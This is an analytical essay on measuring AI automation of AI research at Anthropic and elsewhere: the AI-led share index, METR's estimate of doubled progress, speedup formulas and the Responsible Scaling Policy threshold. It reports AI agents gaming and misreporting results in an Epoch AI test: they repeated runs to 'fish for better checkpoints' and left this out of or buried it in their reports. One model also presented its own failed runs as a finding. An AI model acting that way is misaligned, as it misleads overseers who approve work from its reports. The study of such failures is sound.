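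Reporters had more trouble with the 90% figure than with the 26%. *Anthropic披露AI发展指标* (2026), a Chinese business news item from 界面, most naturally means that Claude led 26% of the work and that over 90% of *those* tasks were at the level of AI collaboration or higher. That can't be right, because all Claude-led work is AL4, which is already above the collaboration level, AL3. KSL wrote that AI "also collaborated with humans" on more than 90% of the work. A reader could take this as a separate body of work and wonder how the two add up to 116%, when the 26% is part of the 90%.

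Most of the remaining 74% is at AL3, where Claude may write nearly all the code while a person decides what comes next. The 74% is therefore not the share of the work that people do.

The index rates kinds of work, and one person's job usually includes many kinds, so an AI-led share of 26% doesn't mean that Claude has replaced 26% of the staff. If Claude leads three of the ten categories an engineer works in, the engineer might spend the time saved on the other seven, or on supervising more agents. In every AL4 category, people still make the requests and approve the results. The AI-led share would be the same whether a company cut jobs because of such a change or hired more people because each of them now gets more done.

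The index also doesn't weight work by how much it improves the model, so the 26% figure shouldn't be read as Claude's share of Anthropic's progress. The AI-led categories may account for a twentieth of the improvement in the next model if they are mostly maintenance, or half if they include the experiments that turn up a better training method. Claude's contribution to AL3 work comes on top of that.

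The comparison between February and August is easy to misread in a similar way. The share grew 26-fold, from 1% to 26%, but Claude did not become 26 times as capable or do 26 times as much. In the bell-curve example, the share at AL3 or higher grew only 2.6-fold over the same period, from 34% to 90%. Both figures describe the same change, so a company could have made the growth look smaller by reporting the second.

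The index can show whether Anthropic is moving toward recursive self-improvement, but not how close it is. The levels are ranks without fixed distances between them, and no value of the AI-led share marks the point at which Claude could build its successor alone. The most consequential misreading is that Anthropic is 26% of the way there. The company bears some responsibility for this, since IT之家 reports that it expects such measures to help show how far away recursive self-improvement is.

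Ben Horowitz, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, has argued that recursive self-improvement is still far off. According to EconoTimes, he named four conditions for it. Each new model would have to need less computing power, take less time to train and be more capable than the last, and the improvement would have to continue from one generation to the next. Horowitz said in October that AI had not yet met any of them. His test is stricter than Anthropic's definition, under which an AI that designed and trained its successor without people would qualify even if the process were slow and expensive. Under either definition, the AI-led share could reach 100% without recursive self-improvement, because at AL4 a person still asks for the work and approves the result.

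## Does a larger AI-led share mean faster progress?

An automation level describes how people and AI divide a piece of work, but not how long the work takes. A laboratory could double its AI-led share and speed up a great deal or hardly at all. Speeding up people's work is also different from speeding up AI progress. AI can help staff work faster than they would without it, and it can also help models improve faster than in some comparison case, such as an earlier year.

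Suppose a team of engineers spends one day in five repairing failed training jobs, and then Claude takes over the repairs. The AI-led share of the team's work rises by 20 percentage points, and the engineers finish a week's work in four days, which is 1.25 times as fast. But if they still have to wait for the same chips to finish the same training run, the next model arrives no sooner, and AI progress hasn't sped up.

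### From the share to the speed of the work

Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, links the share of work that AI takes over to the speed of the whole. The computer architect Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the parts of a job they can divide among themselves, so the other parts limit the total gain. If a fraction *f* of the work goes *s* times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole goes

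1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

times as fast. The bottom of the fraction is the time the job now takes, as a proportion of the old time.

If the 26% of work that Claude led in August took no time at all and everything else stayed the same, the work as a whole would go 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. Another 64% or so of the work was at AL3. If that also went twice as fast, the total time would fall to 0.10 + 0.64/2, or 0.42, of the original, and the work as a whole would go about 2.4 times as fast. In this example the AL3 work adds more speed than the AI-led work does because it is a much larger share of the total.

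AI-led work takes some time because people have to request, follow and approve it. The last three rows of the table assume this work goes five times as fast.

| AI-led work (26%) | AL3 work (64%) | Other work (10%) | All work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes no time | Unchanged | Unchanged | 1.35 times as fast |
| Takes no time | 2 times as fast | Unchanged | 2.4 times as fast |
| 5 times as fast | 1.25 times as fast | Unchanged | 1.5 times as fast |
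| 5 times as fast | 2 times as fast | Unchanged | 2.1 times as fast |
| 5 times as fast | 4 times as fast | Unchanged | 3.2 times as fast |

Every row has the same AI-led share, yet the overall speed varies by more than a factor of two. In the fourth row, moving another 26% of the work from AL3 to AL4 would double the AI-led share but raise the overall speedup only from 2.1 times to about 2.5. As long as the last 10% of the work stays unchanged, automating the rest can't make the whole more than ten times as fast.

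The formula's fractions must be shares of the time people would need without AI, but Anthropic's 26% may be a share of categories or tasks. If the AI-led categories made up 13% of that time, the result in the first row would be 1.15. If they made up 40%, it would be 1.67.

### Compute, waiting and extra work

Researchers who work faster also need somewhere to run their experiments. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a rough formula for this. If staff work *L* times as fast and have *C* times as much compute for experiments, research goes

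*L*<sup>0.55</sup> × *C*<sup>0.45</sup>

times as fast. With the same chips (*C* = 1), staff who work four times as fast get research done only about 2.15 times as fast.

Research here means finding better algorithms, which Redwood says accounts for about two thirds of AI progress. The other third comes from using more compute to train the models, and faster staff don't speed that up. The speedup of AI progress is therefore 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or about 1.75. The table applies the same steps to other speeds, including the two calculated with Amdahl's law.

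| Speedup of people's work | Speedup of research | Speedup of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.35 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 2.15 | 1.75 |
| 5.3 | 2.5 | 2 |

So a laboratory where AI does large parts of 90% of the work might still improve its models only 1.4 times as fast. The exponents are uncertain, though. Redwood considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 at least somewhat plausible for the first exponent. With staff who work four times as fast, AI progress would then be 1.3 to 2.1 times as fast.

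The formula describes progress at a given moment. Over time, researchers use up the easier improvements, and each new one takes more work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that people's work would therefore have to keep getting faster just to hold AI progress at twice its old rate. She estimates that doubling progress requires people's work to speed up by a factor of roughly four to nine at first, and perhaps ten after several months. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic.

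Some delays don't depend on how fast anyone works. If an idea takes two days to program and its test takes five days to run, an agent that writes the program in an hour or two cuts the cycle from seven days to just over five, which is about 1.4 times as fast. With enough chips, the researcher can test several ideas at once, but that doesn't help when each experiment depends on the result of the last. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them. Testing more ideas helps, but the gain is smaller than the saving in programming time suggests, since the skipped ideas were probably the less promising ones.

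AI also leads people to do work they would otherwise have left undone. Anthropic reported that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of software errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. But Anthropic hadn't assigned anyone to spend four years on them, presumably because the fixes weren't worth that much to it. Counting them as four years of progress would exaggerate the benefit, but leaving them out would ignore a real improvement.

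### Code counts and staff estimates

The share of merged code that Claude wrote, which Anthropic put at more than 80% in June, is also weak evidence of faster progress. In 2025, Redwood Research guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of low-value code.

The eightfold rise since 2024 in the code that the typical engineer merges per day is more informative. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to work out what it implies for research. Kwa assumes that researchers spent about half their time coding before they had AI. If AI made coding eight times as fast and people kept producing code and everything else in the old proportions, Amdahl's law would give 1/(0.5 + 0.5/8), or about 1.8. But people tend to do more of what has become cheap. Kwa's simplest model, a standard one in economics,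 has researchers still spend half their time coding, which gives them eight times as much code and the same amount of everything else. Their output then grows by a factor of

8<sup>0.5</sup> ≈ 2.8

Both results come from a more general formula in Kwa's analysis:

[*βg*<sup>*σ*−1</sup> + (1 − *β*)]<sup>1/(*σ*−1)</sup>

Here *β* is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, *g* is how many times faster AI makes coding, and *σ* measures how easily extra code makes up for a shortage of other work. When *σ* is 0, extra code is useless without a matching amount of other work, and the formula becomes Amdahl's law. As *σ* approaches 1, the formula becomes the simpler model, *g*<sup>*β*</sup>.

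The eightfold increase in code helps to choose between them. If researchers had needed code and other work in fixed proportions, even infinitely fast coding would only have doubled the amount of code, because the other half of their work would have been no faster. So they must have changed the mix. For values of *σ* from 0.5 to 2, Kwa's estimate stays close to 2.8. It falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI helps less with high-stakes code, and Kwa settles on about 2.5. By Redwood's formula, that would make AI progress about 1.4 times as fast.

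The weakest assumption is that the new code is as useful as the old. Kwa notes that in a METR trial from early 2025, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing by a middle value of 1.83 would reduce Anthropic's eightfold increase to about 4.4 and Kwa's estimate to about 2. Some of the additional code may also do little for research. Kwa writes that people at METR have used AI to redo a project's entire statistical method for a single check. But the estimate also assumes that AI helps only with code, which is probably too pessimistic. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

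Anthropic also polled its research staff in March. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should have excluded much of the additional work. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

Redwood objected that "four times as productive" could mean several things. It could mean that repeating last week's work without AI might have taken the company four times as long. That is a weaker claim than saying AI helps as much as having every employee think, write, program and hold meetings at four times the normal speed. Hiring four times as many people would also be less useful than speeding up everyone already there. Redwood thought it very unlikely that AI was as useful as a fourfold speedup of everything. Its low-confidence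 guess was a speedup of 1.55 times, or 1.75 times for research engineering alone. *My picture of the present in AI*, published shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, had put the speedup of research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times, up from 1.4 at the start of the year.

Redwood also questioned how Anthropic got from the poll to the speed of AI progress. Anthropic wrote in its April report on Mythos Preview that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it was seeing. Taken literally, ten times a fourfold gain means staff would have to work about 40 times as fast, while under Redwood's formula 5.3 times as fast would be enough. Either Anthropic had a very different model of research or its "four times" didn't mean what readers would assume. Redwood asked Anthropic to publish the exact question and its own best estimate.

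METR had made similar complaints about a different staff survey, which Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report. METR found that the survey had too few respondents, answer options that were too coarse, and poorly framed questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. METR agreed that the risk from automated research was very low then, but only because of evidence from elsewhere. It added that the report had overlooked the chance that AI would speed up research substantially long before automating all of it.

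METR also distrusted such surveys because of its early-2025 trial. As Kwa recounts, developers in that trial thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. The trial shows that people can get even the direction of the effect wrong, but its result can't be used to correct Anthropic's poll, because the models were much weaker then and some of the developers had little practice with them.

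### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November, avoids some of these problems by measuring how fast the models improved. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. According to METR's description, as quoted by Mowshowitz, Anthropic also gave them forecasts for a future model and its own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also lists employee surveys among the study's sources.

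METR had wide access, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor got a chance to try the unreleased models itself, Brinsa reports. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. One member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

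Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and gradable answers. METR wrote that it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. News reports often simplified the comparison period. For example, Chan and Huamani wrote that Anthropic was moving twice as fast as a year earlier, but METR compared the recent pace with an average over about a year and a half.

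The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into a single score. Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other reasonable assumptions, such as a different spread of difficulty among the test questions, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

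When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. If Anthropic's progress was unusually slow or its scores too low before late 2025, the later improvement would look larger than it was. The estimate is also less reliable because the best models already solve most of the questions on many of the benchmarks.

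It also matters whether Anthropic's progress became permanently faster or made a single jump with Mythos Preview. In the forum post *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a jump followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before also fitted well. Brinsa reports that METR's data on newer, unreleased models made a lasting change look more likely than a jump alone. Outsiders who knew only the released models would have had weaker grounds for that conclusion.

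METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps 80%, though other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace of progress doubled and 80% of the increase came from AI, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. If the overall speedup was 1.3 or 3 times instead, AI alone would have made progress about 1.2 or 2.6 times as fast.

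One alternative cause is hiring, which a researcher told METR was probably the biggest factor. Another is a change in the models themselves. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. But AI companies were already selling reasoning models well before October 2025, so these models also raised the earlier rate in METR's comparison. They are therefore a poor explanation for a further acceleration after that date, unless improvements to the method itself also sped up.

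In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure for their own work, estimating on average that the company's best internal model made them 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very loose evidence because people voted with emoji. The estimate is still consistent with a doubling of AI progress. Redwood's formula would convert a 12-fold speedup in people's work to roughly a threefold speedup in AI progress, and Cotra's allowance for harder problems would reduce that to a little over twofold. This agreement is suggestive, but the polls could easily be off by a factor of two or three.

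METR also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, though staff saw early signs that it might soon. This fits the index's finding of no work at AL5, but it isn't independent confirmation, because METR may have seen the same data. Bot Mutiny's summary of METR's evidence doesn't mention the index, but the internal data on AI use or the evidence that Anthropic redacted could have included it.

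The redactions hide much of the case for METR's conclusion, including important intermediate measurements, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR reported finding no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but it couldn't publish the analysis. It acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, defended the redactions but accepted that they made the work harder to check. The published benchmark estimate of 1.9 supports METR's conclusion, but it depends heavily on the method of analysis, and readers can't judge how much the redacted evidence strengthens the case for a doubling.

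METR's dates are evidence against a simple link between the AI-led share and the speed of progress. The models began to improve faster after October 2025, but in February the AI-led share was still under 1%, so work at AL4 can hardly have caused the early acceleration. Hiring, other changes, and AI that helped people at AL2 or AL3 may have contributed. Research also takes months to reach a finished model, so scores from October 2026 can reflect only part of the effect of the 26% that Claude led in August. If AI-led work speeds up progress, much of the evidence will come from later models.

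### The early warning threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling more dangerous models, includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. As Cotra describes the July 2026 version, Anthropic meets the threshold only if it observes or expects progress in overall capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The speedup must also plausibly come from AI automating that research, rather than from more compute or other inputs.

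In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Brinsa writes that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

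METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as its main assessment, agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed the "early warning threshold", which is most likely the one for dramatic acceleration. These findings are compatible because an early warning is useful only if it comes before the danger, and a company can develop AI twice as fast as before while its current models are still too weak to cause a catastrophe.

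Cotra went further and concluded from METR's main assessment that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. That reading is reasonable, but the policy and the assessment use different baselines. METR compared the recent pace with an average for March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy uses the *fastest* sustained rate before AI contributed much. If that rate was 20% above METR's average, a doubling by METR's measure would be only a 1.67-fold increase under the policy.

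The second condition can also be read in two ways. METR's estimate of 80% satisfies it if AI only has to be a plausible main cause, but the 1.8 implied by METR's figures falls just short if AI has to account for the whole doubling by itself. Anthropic's wording in April was close to the stricter reading, when it wrote that it was well short of a doubling attributable to AI. In early November, it said in the filing for its stock market launch that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

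## Does leading a task mean doing it well?

Anthropic's threshold concerns research that makes models better, and the AI-led share doesn't measure whether the research Claude leads improves them. At AL4, people accept most of what Claude produces, so the level implies some competence. But people also approve mediocre work, and the level is the same whether the work is trivial or determines how good the next model will be.

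Suppose an engineer asks Claude to update the software on a laboratory's test machines. Claude installs the new versions and repairs whatever breaks, and the engineer approves the result. If Claude makes a mistake, a test fails within minutes and someone loses an afternoon of work.

The laboratory also asks Claude to choose how much computer code, mathematics and ordinary web text to include in the training data for its next model. Claude designs small trial runs, interprets them and recommends a mixture, and the head of research asks a few questions and approves it. This is AL4 too. But if the full training run costs $200 million, a mixture that makes training 5% less efficient wastes $10 million. The laboratory may never notice, because it will not train the same model again on a better mixture to compare.

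Quality is therefore often hardest to assess in the work where it matters most. Judging it requires separate tests in which someone grades the AI's work.

### Tests with a fixed score

AI does best when its goal is a number it can check as often as it likes. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by giving it code that trains a small model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic cautions that these figures depend heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so they don't mean that real training could go 52 times as fast. The comparison between models is more informative because they all started from the same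 code.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people worked with AI on a similar problem. METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of their own working time to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model (trains it further for a particular purpose). Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast. The pilot covered a single task and had no group working without AI, but it measured results instead of asking people how productive they felt.

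Anthropic's April experiment, in which agents closed 97% of a performance gap and two researchers closed 23%, also had a fixed score. The agents could test an idea, share the result with each other and try again. They worked for 800 hours in total, while two people working for a week put in roughly 80. The agents' work cost $18,000, or about $22 an hour, so a laboratory could easily afford the extra hours. The experiment is good evidence that agents can search through many ideas cheaply, but weaker evidence that their individual ideas were better than the researchers'.

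A fixed score isn't always enough. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe an Epoch AI test of whether agents could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had never seen. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI gave Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips each, cut them off from the internet, and asked for a new method that would beat a strong existing one. The result was the share of the human method's gain that the agent's method achieved:

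(agent's score − existing method's score) / (SDPO's score − existing method's score)

On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35%. But its method made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared scores after similar training times and left out improvements that broke the rules, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from methods Sol had already learned. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

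Both agents reported better results than their methods justified. They repeated nearly identical training runs, and random variation made a useless method look good. For example, if scores vary with a standard deviation of half a point, the best of ten identical runs will be about 0.8 points above the average. Both agents recognised the problem in their working notes and went ahead anyway. Fable 5 wrote that it was repeating runs "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned the repeats only in passing in its final report, and Sol left them out of its report entirely. A supervisor at AL4 who read only the reports could easily have approved both methods.

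Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, but this helped them less than one might expect. Astra partly rebuilt the method and got the highest score of any model, but fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to build it and gave up after several disappointing experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that coming up with ideas and carrying them out both remain obstacles.

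The gap between 97% in April and 15% in October is partly due to the human work chosen for comparison. Anthropic used whatever two researchers achieved in a week. Epoch AI used a published method, and researchers usually publish methods that work. Most research ideas fail, so a capable person with the same 3,000 hours of computing might have failed too. The 15% result shows that the agents didn't match one successful human method, but not how they compare with a typical researcher's attempt.

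### Research that experts graded

Much research has no score to aim at, because part of the job is deciding what evidence would answer the question. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on this kind of work with "shadow evaluations". An agent was given the main question from an unpublished paper, and the researchers who wrote that paper graded the result as if they were reviewing it for a leading conference. The agent couldn't find the answer online, and the reviewers had already spent months on the question.

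One of the two questions was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when new data differs from what a model for tables of numbers was built to handle. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each for six days, with $3,000 for AI use, further computing credit, and full web access. On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), the authors gave the persona paper 2 and the data paper 1.

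The engineering went much better than the research. The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed every technical problem except a bug in the software that controlled them. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made predictions had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The reviewers found the agents' first hypotheses similar to their own.

The agents then abandoned those hypotheses after tests that were too small to be conclusive. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but chose its approach after five. A separate AI reviewer criticised the drafts over about fifteen rounds and never recommended acceptance, yet the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent. One of the reviewers, Viet Nguyen, objected that an agent had concluded that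 a model contained no useful signals after trying a few without success.

This arrangement looks like AL4. People supplied the question, repaired the controlling software, extended the deadline and asked for a more readable draft, while the agent chose the methods and did the work. A judge whose rating was based only on who did what could give it the same level as a project that produced an excellent paper. In a laboratory, people would probably redo a rejected project. That should lower the rating, but only if the evidence included the redone work.

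Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the results. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Conference reviewing is also unreliable. When NeurIPS, where the original papers were submitted, had two committees judge the same submissions, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. But scores of 1 and 2 are far from borderline, and Kirgis and colleagues saw nearly all the same failures when they repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents had six days while the authors had months, but the agents left so much money unspent that more time alone might not have helped.

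Epoch AI has also graded six models on 11 tasks from its own everyday work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. In one pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

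For newer models, Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports averages of 82% for Fable 5.2 and 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra, though they score similarly on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. None of the six models tested met the standard for employees on any task, but two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt.

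A model can average 82% and still rarely complete a task properly. If a task has ten requirements and the model has an independent 82% chance of meeting each, it will meet all ten only about 14% of the time. At 65%, it will do so about 1% of the time. In practice, mistakes tend to cluster in the same tasks, so complete successes are more common than this, but one serious mistake is still enough for an employer to send the work back.

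The lack of passes is also partly due to how Epoch AI chose the tasks. It removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its own work. A test that drops tasks once AI can do them will keep showing failures. Epoch AI also studies AI models rather than building them, so its work differs from a frontier laboratory's.

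Claude's 76% success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks, reported by Anthropic, looks better than these results, but "open-ended" has a narrower meaning there. The engineer isn't sure at the start what the answer looks like, but can recognize success. For example, with the upgrade that crashed thousands of training jobs, everyone could tell when the crashes stopped. Staff also choose which problems to give Claude, and mistakes that both the user and the Claude judge miss don't lower the rate.

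People also miss mistakes in each other's code. Anthropic found that an automated review by Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its public website. Many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though opinions differed. There is reasonable evidence that AI-led work can be good in everyday engineering. The evidence is much weaker for research in which the agent has to judge whether its own answer is good.

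### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September, OpenAI reported a milestone that sounds like an automation level. *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company has met its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

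Agents still need a good deal of help. OpenAI found that more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed human intervention. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November, agents were completing, without help, 46% of the tasks that take people two to four hours. Results varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex programming tasks on the software that runs finished models.

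None of these figures translates into an automation level, because an intervention can be almost anything. Suppose people intervened in 55 of 100 successful tasks. If each intervention was a single correction, all 100 tasks fit AL4, which allows a supervisor to correct the work. If people took over directing the work each time, 55 tasks fit AL3 and 45 fit AL4. Counting only successful tasks also leaves out failures and work that nobody gave to an agent. If one task failed for every success, those 45 would be 22.5% of all delegated tasks.

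The tasks without interventions aren't AL5 either, since a person still asked for them and judged the results. OpenAI used a framework from Epoch AI to sort its agents' activity into six phases of research, according to *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Pogorelec, 2026). That shows where agents are active, but they can be very active in a phase that people direct closely. By mid-August, agents at OpenAI put in 3.1 workdays for every eight hours of human labour, but that figure would be no lower if much of their work were discarded.

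### Will people keep choosing the questions?

The AI researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) expected engineering to be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. The 2026 tests support this expectation so far. People still disagree about whether research judgement is a lasting human advantage or the next skill that AI will acquire.

Anthropic's most direct evidence comes from real coding sessions between January and March 2026. Its researchers found 129 moments when a person investigating an open-ended problem had taken a detour. They showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion or the person's choice was better. Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, beat the person's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of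 the time in April.

These were moments at which the person was known to have chosen badly. On another 127 moments at which the person's next move was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The two results can be combined. If a fraction *d* of all moments are detours, a model with these win rates beats the person in

0.64*d* + 0.20(1 − *d*)

of cases. With one detour in every five moments, that is about 29%. The model would win more than half the time only if people chose badly at over two thirds of the moments. This may underrate the model, since matching a strong move presumably didn't count as a win. But nobody carried out the model's suggestions, so the judge was comparing a real step, with known consequences, to an untested one.

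The improvement from 51% to 64% is more useful evidence than either number alone, because the selection was biased in the same way for both models. Anthropic argues that "research taste" may be another ability that AI lacks for a time and then acquires, as happened with explaining jokes and solving linguistic riddles. It also sees daily research as largely a series of decisions about what to do next, so a model that keeps getting better at them could eventually run a whole investigation.

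The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues casts doubt on that last step. The two agents often backed out of small dead ends, but neither fundamentally changed its approach after the first ten hours, even though the reviews remained negative. An agent can take sensible steps within a project that it should have abandoned.

The best argument for a lasting human advantage is that it's harder to train AI to choose good research questions than to do tasks with clear scores. Developers can train a model to write faster code by having it make thousands of attempts and rewarding the ones that run fastest. A research question might take months and a great deal of computing to prove worthwhile, nobody learns what would have happened if the team had chosen another, and experts often disagree about the result. Two leading members of Kirgis's team argue in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet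 do open-ended AI research* that faster progress on tasks with clear scores, such as making models more efficient, won't lead to broad recursive self-improvement. They acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in this debate, and recruited collaborators who don't all share it.

But people also learn judgement from slow and ambiguous feedback, over perhaps a few dozen projects in a career. It is hard to see why a machine couldn't learn it too, although current models may need far more examples than people do. AI reviewers might eventually supply those examples. In the shadow evaluations, they spotted many of the faults that the human experts considered most serious. If they can tell good research from bad, developers could use their verdicts as a training score. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility, but point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected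 everything would have done just as well.

Some people think AI research could speed up a lot even if this skill stays human. Jack Clark, replying to a reader of the newsletter Import AI, conceded that there was little evidence of AI producing major new insights, but expected improvements in engineering alone to make companies faster and more efficient. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* assumes that much of AI research is essentially software engineering. Anthropic says that if Claude did everything except set the direction, each researcher could steer far more work.

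How much that would help depends on how much time judgement takes. By Amdahl's law, if setting the direction takes 5% of researchers' time and AI makes everything else instant, research can go at most 20 times as fast. If it takes 30%, because people also have to read the results, notice the inflated ones and decide when to give up, the limit is about 3.3 times. Given the misleading reports in Epoch AI's test, 30% may be closer for now.

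The evidence so far supports a human advantage over the models of 2026 but gives little indication of how long it will last. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test with newer models on more papers. A laboratory could test more directly who chooses better research questions by having researchers and Claude separately rank the same proposed projects before anyone starts them. It would then have to run a random selection, including some that both had ranked low, and see whose favourites did better. That would be expensive, but it would compare the two on choices whose outcomes nobody knew beforehand.

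## Using the index to compare and regulate laboratories

If OpenAI announced that its AI led 40% of its research and development, nobody could tell whether OpenAI was ahead of Anthropic. Anthropic's figure of 26% depends on a list of work from its own records, ratings by its own model, and its own choice of departments. A rival that copied the method exactly would still get a different list, because its staff would have done different work in the month it sampled.

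### What a fair comparison would need

Statisticians face the same problem when they compare countries' death rates. A country with many old people can have a higher death rate even if its hospitals are excellent, so statisticians apply each country's rate at each age to one standard population. The same correction would work for laboratories.

Two laboratories that use AI in exactly the same way can have different AI-led shares if their mix of work differs. For example, AI might lead all repairs of failed jobs at laboratories A and B, and nothing else. If repairs make up 40% of the work at A, because it is in the middle of a large training run, and 15% at B, their AI-led shares are 40% and 15%. On a common list that gives repairs a weight of 25%, both would score 25%. Companies should probably publish both kinds of figure, since AI does lead more of A's work.

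Epoch AI's six categories could form the top layer of a common list. Each laboratory would sort its own most detailed categories under them, and an outside body would set the weights. Sorting takes judgement, and some work will exist at only one laboratory, so somebody would have to settle disputes.

The companies' judges would also have to apply the scale in the same way. An outside body could write 200 descriptions of work, agree on a level for each and have every company's judge rate them. If one judge rated 50 descriptions AL4 and another rated 70 AL4, a gap of ten percentage points between the two companies' AI-led shares might come entirely from the judges. The descriptions would have to stay secret until the test, or companies could tune their judges to them. Experts would disagree about some of the levels, as Anthropic's employees did, and those cases would show where the rubric needs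 clearer wording.

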